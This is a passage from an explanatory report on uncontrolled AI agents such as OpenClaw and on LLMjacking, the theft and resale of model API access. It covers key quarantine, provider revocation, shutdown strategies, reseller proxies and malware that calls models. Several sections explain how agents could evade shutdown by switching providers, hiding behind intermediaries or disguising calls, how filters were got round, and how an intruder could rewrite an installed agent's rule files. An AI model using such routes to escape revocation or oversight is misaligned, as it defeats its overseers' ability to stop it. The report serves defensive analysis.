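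Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident when they post code on a site such as GitHub. AWS searches public code and other sources for these keys and automatically attaches a quarantine policy to those it finds. The policy blocks certain actions but leaves the key otherwise working, because the owner's own systems may depend on it. AWS then opens a support case and notifies the owner by email and on the account's dashboard.

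The current AWS policy blocks calls to models on Bedrock, the launch of new servers and the creation of new users and keys. It stops a host that relies on the key to call a remote model as effectively as deleting the key would. It is much weaker against an agent that already has a GPU server, because AWS designed the policy to leave existing resources running.

Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reports that AWS extended the list of blocked actions in October 2024 in response to real attacks that used stolen keys in new ways, but warns that the list was still limited. Scanning also can't catch a key that a thief copies from a private computer and never publishes. The owner has to notice the charges and then delete the key or remove its permissions, as AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes.

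The account holder is billed first for unauthorised use. They may be able to negotiate, but they can't count on a refund. AWS says its quarantine is meant to limit unauthorised charges, and its support staff help remove the key, but its explanation of the process includes no promise to cancel the charges. When reporting delays let spending exceed a cap, Google Cloud holds the customer responsible for the excess. If a prepaid Gemini balance goes below zero, Google deducts the shortfall from the next purchase.

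Who pays for calls made with a stolen key affects how quickly the account holder and the provider want to act. An account holder who has to pay has a strong reason to revoke the key but may not know it was stolen. The provider has better data, but it may earn money from the calls if the customer pays for them. If the customer refuses to pay, or the card was stolen too, the provider bears the loss.

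### One revocation can stop a thousand hosts

If a thousand copies of an agent share an API key, deleting the key stops all of them at their next call. The key's owner or the provider can do this without knowing where the host machines are, who owns them or how the agent got there. Closing the account also disables any other keys that belong to it.

Botnets have central points, such as the servers that send them commands, but the authorities usually need legal action in several countries to seize them. In 2021, police from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year. A model provider can enforce its own terms on its own computers much faster and without going to court.

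An agent that loses access to its model can't work out what to do next, including how to get another key. It stops unless its operator has prepared spare keys or an ordinary script that switches to a second provider, much as malware authors build in backup servers.

Revoking access leaves the framework and identity files on the host, so the agent can continue with its memory intact as soon as someone supplies a new key. A single revocation also stops far fewer agents if each host uses a different account, such as the machine owner's. The provider then has to find and stop each account separately, unless it can recognise what they have in common.

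The strongest models come from a few companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an operator who insists on using one has few providers to choose from. Heim and colleagues say that the most advanced AI work also depends on a small number of very large cloud companies. They say these companies could, among other things, disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They write mainly about firms that rent out hardware, but add that firms selling access to ready-made models could play a similar role.

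### Four ways to shut an agent down

eggsyntax, whose argument about self-copying agents appeared earlier, considers four main ways to stop one that nobody controls. The first difficulty in every case is noticing it, because from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

A hosting company can shut down the server an agent runs on. This works well with an ordinary host but less well if the agent hides its location or runs on a distributed network that no single company controls. eggsyntax suggests that hosting companies plan how to find servers that often call model providers and check those servers for dangerous behaviour.

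The model provider can refuse an unsupervised agent's calls, for example by adding instructions that make its models recognise and reject work for such agents. Payment companies can cut off the agent's money. This is fairly easy with credit cards but may be much harder with cryptocurrency, since an agent could move to new tokens faster than anyone could block the old ones. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the agent's framework. People found many flaws in OpenClaw in early 2026, but its developers were fixing them quickly.

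These methods differ in how many agents a single action can reach. Shutting down a server removes one host, or a few. Exploiting a flaw in a framework could in principle reach every host that has not installed the fix, but breaking into other people's machines to stop an agent may well be illegal. Only model providers and payment companies can stop a large group of agents at once in the normal course of business, and only the provider, of these two, can see what the agents are doing.

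eggsyntax expects the provider's refusal to work only partially. An agent can change to another model or provider, and it can disguise its calls. In early 2026 only the most advanced models could run an agent for long, which limited the alternatives, but eggsyntax predicted that more models would become good enough, including open ones. By the end of the year there were far stronger open-weight models to choose from.

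### Switching providers and hiding behind intermediaries

Changing models is easy with a framework such as OpenClaw. According to Trilogy AI's *Power OpenClaw for Pennies with Kimi K2 & Codex*, a guide for nontechnical readers, OpenClaw supports dozens of providers, and users can switch just by asking their agent. The agent's identity files carry over, although a weaker model may do the work less well.

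When a provider cuts off an agent, someone must open and fund an account with another provider and pass any checks it makes, or find a key that already works. This is an obstacle even if the agent can run on a hundred other models. It is small for a person with a credit card but probably much larger for an agent with no money or legal identity of its own. An operator who needs hundreds of accounts has to repeat the process for each one.

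Intermediaries make switching easier still. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers access to many providers' models through one account. If one model becomes unavailable, they can choose another without opening a new account. By May 2026, OpenClaw users had sent 6.95 trillion tokens through OpenRouter to 390 models, according to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*. The busy agent in the cost example would take about 1.1 million hours to use that many tokens.

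When an intermediary pays for a customer's API calls with its own account, the provider knows the intermediary but may know little about the person or agent behind a request. The provider still receives the text of the request, so it can refuse to answer. But to stop the customer, it needs the intermediary's help or has to block the intermediary along with everyone else who uses it.

This moves the choke point to the intermediary, which has its own keys, balances and records, and can close an account as easily as Anthropic can. AWS plays a similar role when it handles payment for Claude, although Anthropic's usual spending caps still apply on one of its services, Claude Platform on AWS. The main gap is intermediaries that don't want to know who their customers are, such as resellers of stolen access.

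### Telling harmful agents from ordinary ones

Google's action against OpenClaw in February 2026 shows how inaccurate detection can be. Subscribers to Google's AI plans had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, by logging in with their own accounts. The agent could then use Gemini models at a flat rate instead of being billed per token through an API key. Google began restricting these accounts without warning. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan, who worked on Antigravity at Google DeepMind, said that "malicious usage" had degraded the service.

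Many of the people affected were paying customers who just wanted to use a popular tool. Some also lost access to other Google services, according to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database. Engineer's Codex reports that people who appealed received automated rejections, and that when one developer created a new account, Google restricted it immediately.

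On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). It kept the ban on using such tools with an Antigravity login and named OpenClaw as one of the banned tools. Users could still run OpenClaw with Gemini through an API key.

The episode suggests that a large provider can recognise a framework's traffic and cut off many users within days. But Google was looking for a tool, which reveals little about what its users intend. Outside tools are also easier to spot when they use subscription logins, because the provider expects those logins to come from its own apps. Customers can use an API key with any program, so an unfamiliar program is no reason for suspicion.

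An unsupervised agent may do nothing unusual for long periods. OpenClaw agents wake every 30 minutes, which is a recognisable pattern, but an agent whose owner is asleep shows the same one. A provider that blocked everything resembling an OpenClaw agent would lose many customers to stop a few harmful agents. It would probably need more specific evidence, such as the same identity files appearing on many unrelated accounts, or repeated attempts to break into other machines.

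### Anthropic's restrictions, and what they did to use

Anthropic went further than Google, but for a similar commercial reason. From 4 April 2026, it stopped subscribers from using their monthly plans to run OpenClaw, and said it would extend this to other outside frameworks. Subscribers could still use Claude with these tools but had to pay for what they used, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The monthly plans suited people who typed questions into a chat window. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

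The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 135,000 OpenClaw instances running at the time. Some users said their costs had risen by 10 to 50 times. The article also puts a full day of autonomous operation at $1,000–5,000 in API charges, which seems far too high for a typical agent. At late-2026 prices, the busy agent costs about $157 a day on Fable 5.2, or $1,210 without caching. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst faced a bill of $25–50 a day for their own work, which was more than they were willing to pay.

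Anthropic later changed the restriction. In May, it announced that subscribers would get a separate credit of $20 to $200 a month, depending on their plan, for outside tools and for agents built with its own software kit. VentureBeat described the credit as a hard cap, and noted that a $20 subscription had previously run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API. Anthropic paused the change just before it was due to take effect on 15 June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026).

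Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that use through third-party apps still counted towards the ordinary subscription limits, though it doesn't name OpenClaw. In October the company added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans, listed at $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. At the prices given earlier, $100 would keep about 16 waiting agents running on Haiku 5.5 all month.

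There is little evidence that any of this reduced the number of agents. Nobody seems to have published counts of OpenClaw instances before and after the April change. OpenRouter still ranked OpenClaw second among all apps by daily use in May, which suggests that many users found another way to pay or moved to cheaper models. Some will have given up, and the cost probably discouraged hobbyists most. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to attract customers unhappy with Anthropic's limits. As long as providers compete for people who run agents, a commercial restriction by one is likely to send much of the traffic to another.

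## How access to paid models is stolen and resold

Someone who can't or won't pay for a language model can run it at a victim's expense with stolen keys, cloud credentials or login sessions, a practice called LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, by analogy with cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. By late 2026 LLMjacking had left some companies with bills of up to $1 million and supplied a black market that sold monthly subscriptions. Most of the customers whose prompts researchers have read wanted to chat rather than run agents, but an agent can use a stolen key just as easily.

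### A vulnerable web server and ten model services

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the attack for which Sysdig coined that name. Thieves broke into a server through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. They stole credentials for the victim's cloud account and tried to use them to reach Claude models that the cloud company hosted.

Sysdig also found the program the thieves used to sort their credentials, which could test them against ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and OpenRouter. It sent just enough requests to find out what each credential could access and what the account's limits were, without giving the models any real work. Where possible, it also checked whether the account logged its prompts, which Bedrock does only if the customer turns logging on.

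The evidence that the thieves meant to resell this access was indirect. Their program referred to an open-source proxy, a server that lets people use many model accounts through one address. A program that identified itself as this proxy had also tried to use models through the victim's account. Resale is the most likely explanation, though a group of friends could share stolen keys in the same way. Brucato suggests that the thieves might instead have wanted to extract the models' training data, but offers no evidence for this.

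Brucato's best-known figure, a loss of $46,000 a day, is a worst case and not a bill that anyone received. The calculation is:

*500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per thousand tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day*

AWS initially limited Claude 2 to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. The model cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens, which averages $0.016 if input and output are equal. To run up a bill of about $46,000 a day at that average, a thief would have to reach the limit in four regions at once, every minute of the day. Long conversations and agents send far more text than they get back, and if 99% of the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost about $23,500 a day. A thief who reached the limits would also lock the victim out of its own models, which could hurt a business more than the bill.

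### Thieves who switch the models on

In the first case, the thieves looked for models that the account's owner had already enabled. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports that thieves were by then trying to enable models themselves. At the time, Bedrock customers had to request access to each model, sometimes with a short form, and AWS approved some requests automatically. Sysdig recorded one attempt that succeeded and others that failed, apparently because the thieves had left the form blank. Once thieves could enable models, many more accounts were worth stealing, because even a company that had never used a language model could be billed for one.

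The thieves had earlier avoided accounts that recorded prompts, but now some of them turned the recording off. They also started using a new way of calling AWS's models within 30 days of its announcement.

Sysdig reports a tenfold rise in requests during July 2024, but most of the requests it counted came in two bursts. Over several months it detected just over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, usually a few hundred a day. Of these, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July, together nearly 90% of the total. Two bursts are weak evidence that the crime was growing rapidly, or of how often thieves were stealing access elsewhere. They are better evidence of how quickly thieves can use stolen access, since the larger burst averaged almost six requests a second.

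Sysdig also raised its estimate of the possible loss to more than $100,000 a day by taking its earlier worst case and assuming that a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, could cost two to three times as much. The burst it saw probably cost far less. If each of the 61,000 requests had 4,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, the total would have been about $2,400 at Claude 2's prices, or $7,200 on a model three times as expensive.

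### From a leaked secret to a paying customer

Later cases follow much the same course as the one Sysdig reported. First a credential leaks, perhaps because a programmer publishes it by accident or an intruder finds it on a server. The thief then checks what it gives access to, usually with a few requests that cost almost nothing. If it works, the thief adds it to a pool of stolen credentials or sells it to someone who runs one.

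The pool of stolen keys sits on a proxy. When a customer sends a request, the proxy attaches one of the keys, passes the request to the model provider and returns the answer. The reseller gives the customer a web address and a password but never shows them the stolen key, so they can't copy or resell it. If a victim revokes one key, the proxy can switch to another, and the customer may not notice.

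Each stage leaves traces, but the victim and the provider are in a position to see different ones.

| Stage | What the victim could notice | What the provider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A secret leaks | The secret in its own public code; a login from an unfamiliar place | Customers' keys in public code |
| The thief tests it | Unusual errors, or checks of the account's recording settings | One address trying keys that belong to many unrelated customers |
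| A proxy pools it with others | Steady traffic from an unfamiliar server; newly enabled models; use in regions where the victim has no business | One conversation continuing on several customers' accounts |
| Customers use it | Exhausted limits; a rising bill | A sudden jump in use; prompts that don't fit the customer's business |

The signs get clearer and more expensive from top to bottom. A victim who watches only the bill will miss the thief's test of the stolen credentials, which costs a fraction of a cent, and will discover the theft only after the thief's customers have started using the account. The provider has a better chance of catching the thief early because it can compare accounts. A company has no reason to suspect theft from a single failed request, but the same request on 50 companies' accounts within an hour is hard to explain innocently. Thieves can make this pattern harder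 to spot by spreading their tests over many addresses and days.

An agent's identity files could also let a provider follow it from one stolen account to the next, because the same text would appear in its requests. Human customers who chat through a proxy send no such repeated text, apart from their app's standard instructions.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against a resale network

Microsoft discovered a resale operation in late July 2024. Someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities with an image generator on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models. Microsoft said in May 2025 that after its staff revoked the key, more stolen keys appeared on an anonymous message board.

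In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on, and the filings became public in January 2025. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, according to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

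Microsoft alleges that some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access at various prices, and the customers made the images. The software combined a proxy that attached the stolen keys with an app that had a simple page for entering prompts, so customers needed no programming skill. According to the complaint, two defendants ran proxies that also reached other companies' AI services, and a third had a version for Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

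The keys came from several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In the complaint, Microsoft alleged systematic theft but conceded that it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained every key. It later said that customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform.

The size of the operation is uncertain. Microsoft refers to thousands of harmful images but gives no total for the stolen usage. It says only that it lost more than $5,000, the minimum for bringing this kind of claim under the US computer fraud law. An anonymous email to its lawyers described a proxy with over 3,500 users and possible thefts worth millions. But several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another, so the email's figures deserve little weight.

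According to the complaint, Microsoft automatically classifies prompts and outputs on Azure by how harmful they are and watches for customers who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. An employee may then review the flagged material, and if the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain. When a thief is using the account, that email goes to the victim and may be the first warning they get.

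This system would miss a thief who does nothing offensive. Three of the unnamed defendants used stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, and an agent that sorted files or wrote ordinary code on a stolen key would look just as harmless. Microsoft also lets some approved customers with sensitive data opt out of the monitoring. It keeps other customers' prompts for up to 30 days and stores each customer's separately, which protects privacy but probably makes it harder to notice one conversation moving between stolen accounts.

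The seizure was the main result of Microsoft's lawsuit. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its own operations, updated in 2026, reports that the court order cut off the group's revenue. The list mentions arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another, but neither in this one. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, a case summary from a legal news service, covers the seizure order but no final ruling. Members of the group reacted to the lawsuit by accusing each other and publishing the lawyers' personal details, which suggests it alarmed them. The lawsuit may well have ended this group's business, but other resellers were soon offering the same service.

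### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Some thieves don't need a key, because organisations that run models on their own servers sometimes leave them open to the internet without a password. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, used a honeypot, a decoy that imitated several such mistakes. Their employer, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

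Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three parts. Bots search the internet for open model servers. Computers linked to a resale website then test those servers, on average two to eight hours after a public scan, to see which models are available and how good their answers are. The website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram, took cryptocurrency and PayPal, and was still operating when Pillar published its findings.

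The 35,000 figure counts sessions rather than thefts, and many of the sessions were apparently unrelated to this reseller. Cohen and Fogel explain in a longer version of the report that the sessions came from several groups. One group ran a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. MCP campaigns produced 60% of the attack traffic by late January, and Pillar had found no confirmed link between this group's campaign and the reseller. Pillar also gives an average of 972 sessions a day, but 35,000 sessions over the stated 40 days would average 875.

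Pillar's evidence links the testing computers to the resale website fairly well, since both used the same infrastructure, but it doesn't show how much of the access the website sold came from open servers. A server that runs a downloaded model can't supply Claude or GPT, so a website offering such a wide range of models probably also used stolen keys, or open servers that pass requests on to somebody's paid account.

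Pillar calls this the first public documentation of a systematic campaign against exposed model servers that included a complete resale business. Microsoft's lawsuit had already described resale in detail a year earlier. But thieves could now find access to sell by scanning for exposed servers, which is easy to automate, instead of waiting for someone to leak a key.

### Bills of up to a million dollars

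The best evidence of actual losses comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in November with Mandiant, the Google business that companies hire after a break-in. Mandiant handled several LLMjacking incidents in 2026. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

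The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Some were service account keys, which let software log in without a person. Others were session tokens, the temporary passes that websites issue after someone logs in. One group collected model keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. Another made a fake sign-up page for a community of language-model users and tricked visitors into pasting in text that contained a working token. The visitors had already logged in, so the thieves didn't need a password or a second security code.

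In several incidents the thieves switched on model services that the victim had never used, as Sysdig had seen in 2024. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one thief kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Deleting one suspicious account would therefore not have ended the theft, because the victim also had to find the credential the thief was using to create new ones.

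According to Google figures quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they or their provider revoked the access. Investigators observed these charges, whereas Sysdig's 2024 figures were estimates.

In the most extreme case, a thief who supplied a reseller made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. That is at least 17 calls and roughly $35 a second. The monthly caps in the usage tiers described earlier would have greatly reduced the loss. At that rate, an account in Anthropic's Start tier would have reached its $500 cap in about 15 seconds, and one in the Scale tier would have reached its $200,000 cap in a little over an hour and a half. On AWS, where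 budget data usually updates every 8 to 12 hours, the theft could have finished before the first alert.

Each call cost almost $2, which is surprisingly high. A call by the busy agent in the earlier example costs about 5 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, or 42 cents without caching. On that model, $2 would pay for 250,000 tokens of uncached input or 50,000 tokens of output. The reseller's customers may have been sending very long histories. Pooling could also have made caching useless. If a proxy sends each step of a conversation to a different account, the provider has to process the whole history again every time, which would raise the victims' bills without costing the reseller anything.

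Google found that the people who break into companies often don't sell the access themselves. It calls the resale services "LLM Mixers" because they combine access from many victims into a single product. In a separate case, a thief registered a web address that resembled that of one of a company's internal machines and used it to pass the company's model access to a reseller. The reseller's customers then used up the company's quotas.

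Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. Cryptojacking earns money slowly, and its profit depends on the price of a cryptocurrency, whereas stolen model keys already have buyers. I find this plausible, but a victim's bill doesn't show how much the thieves earned. One victim lost $1 million in a night. A reseller that charges $60 a month for its unlimited plan would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month.

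### How far to trust the figures

All the security companies that have published figures on LLMjacking sell protection against it. Sysdig sells cloud monitoring, Pillar sells a platform for securing AI systems, and Google sells cloud services and Mandiant's investigations. Microsoft had a different motive, since it wrote its complaint to win a case.

The companies' accounts of how the theft works are probably reliable. Sysdig and Microsoft independently found the same open-source proxy in use, and Google described the same arrangement under a new name two years later. Rivals could also check these claims and embarrass a company that got them wrong.

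Figures on the scale of theft need more careful interpretation because they come from biased samples. Mandiant sees companies whose problems were serious enough to hire investigators, and which were often rich enough to lose a million dollars before noticing. A victim who loses $300 and deletes the key will not appear in its data. A honeypot has the opposite bias, since it attracts every automated scan, including scans by thieves who would never have found a customer. None of the companies has published a count of stolen accounts or an estimate of total losses, so the typical theft could be much smaller than the ones that make headlines.

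Old estimates also circulate as if they were new. ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business’ AI bill fast* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a ZDNet article, gave Sysdig's $100,000 a day as a current estimate in September 2026. Sysdig had derived that figure two years earlier from the quotas and prices of models that were obsolete by 2026. Google reported real charges of that size five weeks after the summary appeared. Sysdig's figure was therefore about right for a very bad day in 2026, but it was not evidence of what victims were losing in 2024.

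Even the observed charges are list prices. The provider's cost of serving half a million calls is lower, and some victims may have negotiated their bills down.

### Who buys stolen access

Sysdig could read some of the prompts written by the thieves' customers because not every thief checked whether the account recorded them. About 95% of the content was role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of this was sexual. About 80% of the prompts were in English and 10% in Korean. The sample dates from 2024 and leaves out more careful thieves, whose customers may well have had more serious purposes.

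Role-play creates demand for stolen keys because enthusiasts can run up large bills. The popular role-play apps are only interfaces, so each user has to connect their own model account. In a long conversation, the app resends the history with every message, as an agent does, which adds to the bill. According to Sysdig, a market grew up to supply these users with access from purchased accounts, free trials, theft and other sources.

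Other buyers want access that no provider will sell them. Amazon and Microsoft restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig traced one set of prompts to a student at a Russian university who was using a stolen AWS account for help with a final-year project, a chatbot for students. Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian but had less evidence of where the people who wrote them were.

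Stolen access is also useful to people a provider has banned, because the provider sees the victim's account instead of theirs. The model can still refuse requests, and the provider's filters still apply. Members of the network that Microsoft sued had to share ways around these, such as describing a celebrity's appearance when the filter blocked the name. If the provider notices the misuse, it bans the victim, and the proxy moves the customer to another key.

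Some buyers may not know that the access is stolen. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), a security engineer's guide to Google's findings, warns ordinary users that a premium AI plan priced far below the provider's own is a red flag. A website that takes PayPal and calls itself a "unified gateway" looks much like a legitimate intermediary such as OpenRouter.

Demand from unattended software is newer and less well documented. In 2024 Sysdig found a thief using a script that queried Claude 3 Opus continuously, saved the answers and started again whenever the model refused. The script did not act on the answers, so it was not an agent. By October 2026, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool on forums that ran on stolen keys. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, warned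 of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies failed to protect their accounts.

### What resellers charge

Documented discounts are large but vary widely. The reseller in Operation Bizarre Bazaar charged 40–60% less than the normal price. One of the LLM Mixers that Google studied charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it called the most advanced models, which was 40–76% less than the $100–250 price of a comparable legitimate subscription. ClawBeat's summary mentions discounts of up to 97%, but this is weak evidence because it gives no product or price.

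At API list prices, the $60 charged for the unlimited plan pays for about nine hours of the busy agent on Fable 5.2. A customer who could run that agent all month on the plan would receive about $4,770 worth of tokens, a discount of nearly 99%. I doubt many customers get this much, because a reseller with a limited supply of keys would probably slow down or remove anyone who used them so heavily, even if the plan was advertised as unlimited.

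Google believes that this reseller could make a profit only with stolen keys. It also traced stolen keys from a victim to the service, which is much stronger evidence than the low price. The price alone doesn't prove the keys were stolen, because providers themselves have sold subscriptions for far less than the same use would cost through the API, and a reseller could buy a few and share each among many customers. It could also pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, which a customer might not notice.

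Customers accept an unreliable service in return. This reseller announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which Google thinks probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. An outage is an annoyance for someone chatting with a fictional character, but an agent that depends on the service would stop mid-task until the reseller found another victim or the agent's operator found another reseller.

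## Agents and malware that run on a victim's model account

Criminals have run software, as well as chats, on model access that other people paid for, but the documented cases are few and small. In most of them, malware sends a model one or two prompts, or a person tries to run a hacking agent on somebody else's server. No agents running on stolen access are known to have found new access for themselves and kept running without people.

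### Malware that asks a model what to do

Some newer malware sends a request to a language model while it runs on the victim's machine and uses the answer, whereas ordinary malware arrives with all its instructions already written. Because the model writes part of the code during the attack, antivirus software has no fixed pattern to look for. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes five examples. Google first reported two of them, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) and the security companies SentinelOne and ESET reported the others.

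| Malware | First reported | Where its model access comes from | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | CERT-UA, July 2025 | The hosting platform Hugging Face, which has free accounts | Windows commands for surveying the machine and collecting data |
| PROMPTLOCK | ESET, August 2025 | An open-weight model on the infected machine | Scripts that list, copy and encrypt files |
| MalTerminal | SentinelOne, September 2025 | A built-in OpenAI key | Ransomware, or code that gives the attacker remote control |
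| PROMPTFLUX | Google, November 2025 | A built-in Gemini key | A rewritten version of the malware's own code |
| QUIETVAULT | Google, November 2025 | An AI tool already on the victim's machine | A search for more passwords and keys |

Only some of these cases, which Fishbein presents as found in the wild, were real attacks. Researchers at New York University wrote PROMPTLOCK as a prototype. SentinelOne had no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal against a victim, and Google considered PROMPTFLUX experimental. The evidence of a real attack is stronger for LameHug, which CERT-UA found in emails sent to Ukrainian government officials.

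In each case the model has a narrow role. LameHug's developers had already decided to survey the machine and steal data from it, and the model only generated the commands to do that. This is closer to a conventional program that uses a model for one step than to an agent that chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one.

It isn't clear whether any of the first four used stolen access. Fishbein can't tell where the keys in MalTerminal and PROMPTFLUX came from, and doesn't establish how LameHug gets the access token that Hugging Face requires. A free account, which needs no payment card and allows a few hundred requests an hour, would be enough.

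Malware like this uses very few tokens. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost less than a tenth of a cent on Haiku 5.5. If 10,000 infected machines each made one such request an hour, the bill would be about $5,100 a month, close to the cost of a single busy agent on Fable 5.2. One free service that Fishbein lists allows about a million tokens a day, which is enough for more than 300 of these requests, though the busy agent would use it up in ten minutes. Inference costs therefore do little to limit malware that calls a model only occasionally.

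### Built-in keys don't last

If malware has a key built in, anyone who captures a copy can extract the key and report it to the provider. To measure how long such keys stay valid, Fishbein and a colleague at another security company searched VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. They found 647 different model keys, mostly in ordinary Android apps whose developers had left a key in the code, and checked whether each one still worked without sending a prompt. Three did, or about 0.5%, and all were Gemini keys from recently uploaded apps.

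Fishbein infers that model providers scan VirusTotal and revoke any keys they find there. That would explain the result, but many of the files were old, and some owners had probably replaced their keys. Either way, a key built into widely distributed malware is likely to stop working soon after researchers get a sample. MalTerminal would fail even with a valid key, because it calls a version of OpenAI's API that the company has since retired.

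A few of the files that contained keys were malicious, including three copies of a well-known password-stealing program, but they didn't necessarily call a model. One file had keys for OpenAI and two other services. Fishbein thinks a thief probably took the keys from a programmer's computer.

### Malware that uses the victim's own AI tools

QUIETVAULT needs no key of its own because it uses an AI coding tool that the victim has already installed, logged into and paid for. It first steals the victim's credentials for GitHub and for NPM, a library of JavaScript code, and uploads them to a GitHub page that the attacker controls. It then looks for a command-line coding tool and prompts it to search the machine for more secrets.

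A model is well suited to searching a victim's files for passwords, because people keep them in many different places and a model can recognise one that a fixed list of search terms would miss. The search is also hard for the provider to notice. The request comes from the victim's own account and computer, through the provider's own program, and coding tools routinely search through files.

The owner may not notice either. Fishbein doesn't give the number of model calls, but 50 calls like the busy agent's would cost less than $3 on Fable 5.2. An owner with a monthly subscription might see no extra charge.

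Revoking one key would not stop QUIETVAULT, because each victim has a separate account. It would be easier for GitHub to remove the attacker's page, but by then the attacker may have copied the stolen credentials. The malware also cannot find extra secrets on a machine without a suitable AI tool.

### Machines that already run an agent

An intruder who wants to run an agent on a hijacked camera has to supply nearly everything, including access to a model. A computer that runs OpenClaw already has an agent program, a working connection to a model and permission to use the owner's files and email. OpenClaw calls its model even while the owner is asleep, so it needs a key or login that works without anyone typing a password. An intruder who takes over the owner's user account on that computer can usually use that key or login too.

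If the intruder copied the key and used it elsewhere, the provider would see requests from an unfamiliar address. Leaving the key in place and working through the installed agent is less conspicuous. The intruder might not even need to add a program, because a few new lines in the text files that set the agent's rules could make it work for the intruder.

The agent's normal activity also helps hide an intruder's calls, since neither its owner nor the provider would be surprised by calls at four in the morning. An intruder who added four short calls an hour to an idle agent's usual two would triple the total. This would add about 20 cents a day to the bill on Haiku 5.5. On Fable 5.2 it would add about $16 a day, which a hobbyist would probably notice.

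Some malware already imitates model API traffic without using a model. The security company Akamai found a strain that disguises messages to its operator as API requests. Its developers evidently expected defenders to let such requests through.

Fishbein's survey suggests that keys in similar software are often poorly protected. It covered about 4,500 machines running eleven kinds of self-hosted AI software. OpenClaw has no results in the survey, but Langflow, a program for building agents and chatbots by connecting blocks on a screen, does. Users often write their OpenAI and Anthropic keys directly into their Langflow designs, where anyone who can open the design can read them. Every confirmed Langflow machine in the survey had a flaw that lets outsiders run code without logging in. Attackers began exploiting that flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure.

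LocalAI, a model server with built-in support for agents, doesn't require a password by default. Fishbein found that 55% of the scanned LocalAI machines were open to anyone, and about 24% passed requests on to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic using the owner's keys. These percentages represent few machines. Fourteen showed signs of a break-in, or 21% of those confirmed, so the confirmed total was probably about 67. If the 24% refers to the same group, about 16 machines let outsiders use access the owner paid for.

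The survey also found gateways, which hold keys for several providers and offer all their models at one address. LiteLLM, a common gateway, checks who is calling only if its owner sets a master key, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*. None of the gateways Fishbein found protected its list of models, and one list had 35 entries. Fishbein takes a visible list as proof that the gateway's keys work. This may be too strong, since a gateway could also produce the list from its own settings, and some of these gateways may have refused an actual prompt.

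An intruder could therefore easily find other people's keys, and on some machines would not even need to read them. There is far less evidence of intruders taking over an installed agent and keeping it running. QUIETVAULT is the closest example, but it uses the victim's tool for only one search.

### Hacking agents on borrowed servers

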